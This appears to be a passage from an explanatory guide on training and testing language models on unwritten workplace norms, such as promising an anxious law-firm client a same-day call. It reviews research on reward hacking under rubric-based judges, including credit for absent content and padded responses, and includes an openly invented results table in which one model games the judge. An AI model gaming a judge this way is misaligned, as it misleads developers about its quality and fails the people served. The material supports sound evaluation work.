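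A developer who rejects a norm should still find out what it was for. Slow codes spare a dying patient pain and spare the family from having to say "let him die". Sprengholz mentions a more honest way to do both, called informed non-dissent, in which the doctor takes responsibility for the decision and tells the family, who can overrule it. The developer could ask nurses and families to help write demonstrations of that conversation, and comparisons in which the better response raises the subject while the patient is still stable. If the model also drafts charts, it needs examples of declining a nurse's request to record a token resuscitation attempt as a full one.

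## Testing whether a trained model follows the norm

Training a model on a norm will almost certainly raise its score, because training favors whatever scores well. But the score comes from a judge model applying a rubric, so a higher score doesn't show that the model learned the norm. Suppose a law firm's model writes to the anxious client, "Ms. Chen always gets back to people quickly." The judge may count this as a promise of a call today, although it isn't one. Or the model's reply may include the promise but bury it in six paragraphs about depositions, which no criterion forbids. Researchers call both of these reward hacking, meaning that the score improves but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

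### Points for things the model did not do

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a rising score reflects real improvement. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge that scored responses during training was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies scored the same responses against the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

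| Judge used in training | Subject | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of these mistakes would occur without hacking, because a verdict that has just changed is more likely than most to be wrong. The steady rise under GPT-4o-mini is more worrying, since it suggests the model was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. On OpenAI's HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that did not show in its training score.

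Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three types. In 36%, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement. In 35%, it inferred something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted something merely related to what the criterion asked for. The paralegal's criterion "Acknowledges the client's worry before declining to answer" is open to the first kind of mistake, because a judge may notice the sympathy and overlook that it came too late. Splitting the criterion in two would help. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

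A more accurate judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. The panel preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for containing something. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this led the model to pad its responses, but they did not test this by changing the weights, and they trained each version only once.

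This is a serious problem for norms of tact, because many of them are about what to leave out. A paralegal who comforts a client in two sentences may score lower than a model that lists every possible reassurance.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied Vacuous Credit, where a response earns credit although the required information or action is entirely absent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

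Vacuous Credit occurs when a judge gives credit for general remarks that don't meet the criterion. To measure how common it is, researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only the general remarks instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left a trace of the required content, so the true rates of Vacuous Credit could be somewhat lower.

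In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The full method also revises the rubric during training and uses pairs of prompts that differ in one fact. It raised one small model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions by 2.46 points compared with ordinary rubric training, and removing the evidence checks reduced that gain by 1.22 points. These figures also come from single training runs.

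A developer can easily copy the deletion test by taking 50 replies that the judge credits with promising a call today, deleting the promise from each, and having the judge score them again. If most replies keep their points, the training isn't rewarding the promise to call.

### Criteria that a judge applies inconsistently

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same reply. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, drop criteria for which this noise is too large. For each request, the model being trained writes 16 responses, and the judge applies every criterion to each response five times. The method then estimates how reliable the average verdict is:

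reliability = B ÷ (B + W/5)

B is the variance from real differences between responses, and W is the variance between repeated verdicts on the same response. If B is 0.04 and W is 0.20, reliability with five verdicts per response is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20/5), or 0.5. With a single verdict per response, it would be 0.17. RAR² keeps a criterion if there is at least a 55% probability that its reliability is 0.5 or more, or if there is too little evidence to decide.

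Models trained this way scored 3.1 to 3.7 points higher on average than models trained on all the criteria. Dropping the same number of criteria at random made the results worse, so the choice of criteria matters.

Yin and colleagues also compared the training verdicts with experts' judgments. On PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions, agreement was 72% to 83% with ordinary rubrics, depending on the judge, and 96% to 98% with RAR². The RAR² figures are hard to accept as stated. With one judge, RAR² dropped about 15% of the verdicts, which could remove at most about 15 percentage points of wrong pass-or-fail verdicts, but these fell by 26 points. The experts also could choose only "pass" or "fail" for ordinary rubrics, while for RAR² they could also choose "drop", and did so for 13% to 15% of verdicts.

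A blind comparison is better evidence. Experts read pairs of answers from the two trained models without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. In 100 medical pairs, they preferred the RAR² model's answer 72 times and the other model's 9 times. In 100 legal and financial pairs, they preferred the RAR² model's answer 79 times and the other model's 18 times.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always accepts "soon" as "today" would pass the reliability check. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more consistent but agreed less with experts.

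The method could also remove the norm from the rubric. A judge is likely to waver over "Makes the client feel foolish", which may be the criterion that paralegals care about most. RAR² protects criteria with weights of at least 8, positive or negative, but the only one in the paralegal's rubric is the ban on predicting the result. The developer should read the list of dropped criteria and either reword the important ones or have people judge them.

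### What workplace benchmarks measure

A developer could instead use an existing test of professional work, if it covers the relevant occupation. The best known, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists registered nurses and lawyers among them, but not paralegals or claims adjusters.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied their own finished versions. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared these with models' versions without knowing which was which, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. Pairs of human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with humans 66% of the time. These figures give half credit when one grader calls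 a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who chose at random among a win, a loss and a tie would reach 56%, so 71% is only moderate agreement.

GDPval carefully tests finished documents, but it does not test unwritten norms. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve "extensive tacit knowledge" or require communication between people. The prompts also supply the full context, and graders considered 89% of them well specified.

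One experiment came closer to ordinary work. The researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. But a manager could have written down the missing details, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 could predict what colleagues would think of its work.

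Scores have risen quickly. In the 2025 paper, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) was reporting scores on a version called GDPval-AA v2, with Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. These are Elo ratings, which rank models against each other, so they can't be compared with the earlier percentages. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score. The professional tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include Agents' Last Exam, which covers long workflows in 55 fields.

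*GDPx* is a newer and harder benchmark, on which the best model scores 12%, but it is no closer to claims work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) include law but deliberately leave out insurance.

Presentation may also affect graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professionals in 14% of GDPval's plain-text comparisons but 45% to 48% of those involving spreadsheets and slides. Layout may not be the reason, because different occupations produce different files. Either way, a model's success with slides is weak evidence that it can write a plain-text reply to a frightened client.

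### A test plan for one norm

To test the norm about calling an anxious client the same day, a developer could do the following:

1. Collect cases from law firms that supplied no training data. Before anyone sees the model's replies, have several paralegals at each firm say what they would do. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the model learned one firm's custom or that the new firm has a different norm.
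2. Write the cases in pairs that differ in one fact, chosen so that it reverses the right answer, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that gives everybody the same answer gets half of the separate cases right but none of the pairs. The fact should be new to the model. If the lawyer was in trial in the training data, put her on a plane.
3. Add cases in which the norm should yield to something more important. For example, the client says her employer doesn't know about the lawsuit and asks the firm not to phone her today.
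4. Have paralegals who did not write the rubric compare replies without seeing it or knowing who wrote them. Include some replies by a working paralegal to show what score is realistic. Remove obvious signs of authorship, since Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognized some models by their style.
5. Give the same cases to the original model, with the firm's handbook and the rules of professional conduct in its instructions. If it does as well as the trained model, the cases don't test anything unwritten. Also try a copy whose instructions state the norm in a sentence or two. If that copy does as well, the firm may not need to train a model at all.

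If a judge model scores any of this, it should score each reply several times. When Yin and colleagues had three recent models grade the same 100 answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same total every time for 76 of the answers, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did so for only 40.

The following results are invented. They compare three models, the original with only the written rules and two trained models, on 50 pairs of cases and on 25 cases in which other considerations should override the norm.

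| Test | Written rules only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the training judge | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Lawyer is free: promises a call today | 12 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Lawyer is on a plane until midnight: gives a time when she can call | 30 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Both cases in the pair right | 8 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Client asks for no calls today: respects this | 22 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
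| After promising a call today to a client whose lawyer is free, messages the lawyer | 9 of 12 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 44 |
| Paralegals prefer its reply to the original model's | – | 46 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Model A has learned the wording but not the norm. It promises a call today to nearly everyone, including clients whose lawyer is on a flight and clients who have asked not to be phoned. It usually doesn't tell the lawyer about the promise. It also has the highest training score and the best result on ordinary days, so a developer who looked only at those two rows would release it. It does worse on most of the other tests than the model with only the written rules.

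Training Model A on more ordinary days would probably make this worse. The developer should first check whether the training data include days when the lawyer can't call. If they do, the developer should then test how Model A handles a lawyer who is in trial. If it gets that case right but still fails when the lawyer is on a plane, it has learned an exception for trials without learning the reason, which is that the firm shouldn't promise a call that won't happen. It then needs examples with many different obstacles to calling.

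Model B mostly follows the norm. Its 40 correct pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, and the real uncertainty is greater because cases from the same firm resemble each other. When clients asked for no calls, it got two fewer cases right than the original model. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that training has made the model promise calls too readily. The developer should write more cases of this kind before release.

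### After release

Norms can change after a model is deployed. If the firm lets clients book their own calls online, an unannounced call from the lawyer may start to seem intrusive. The developer can rerun the paired cases on the model every few months and have paralegals answer them again. If only the paralegals' answers have changed, the norm has probably changed, whereas a change in only the model's answers is more likely due to a software update.

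Practitioners' corrections provide new data with little extra work. When a paralegal rewrites a model's reply before sending it, the original and the rewrite form a preference pair. The software should also prompt her to identify which fact in the case made the reply wrong, as in ripple-down rules. A second paralegal should confirm the correction before it enters the training data, because people also rewrite things out of habit.

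Corrections miss the mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 replies in a month and paralegals correct 40. The developer has other paralegals read a random 100 of the remaining 960, and they find 6 that break the norm. That suggests about 58 more bad replies, though with a sample this small the true number could be from about 27 to 120. If 58 is right, the paralegals corrected only 40 of 98 bad replies. They may also have missed the more important kind, because a missing promise is harder to notice than a rude sentence. Reading a random sample becomes more important as people come to trust the model and check it less.

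The rubric will also need revising, and a revised rubric may not suit the next model. Fan and Yoon took the final rubric from a completed training run and used it to train a fresh copy of the original model. On HealthBench's hardest questions, this recovered only 5% of the gain from the full method. They suggest that the rubric had come to fit the mistakes the first model was making late in its training.

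Finally, a developer can test whether the model changes what happens to clients by introducing it in randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the rest. The 2025 trial of the CONCERN warning system randomized hospital units in this way. A law firm could use its phone records to compare how many anxious clients in each group of offices heard from their lawyer the same day.
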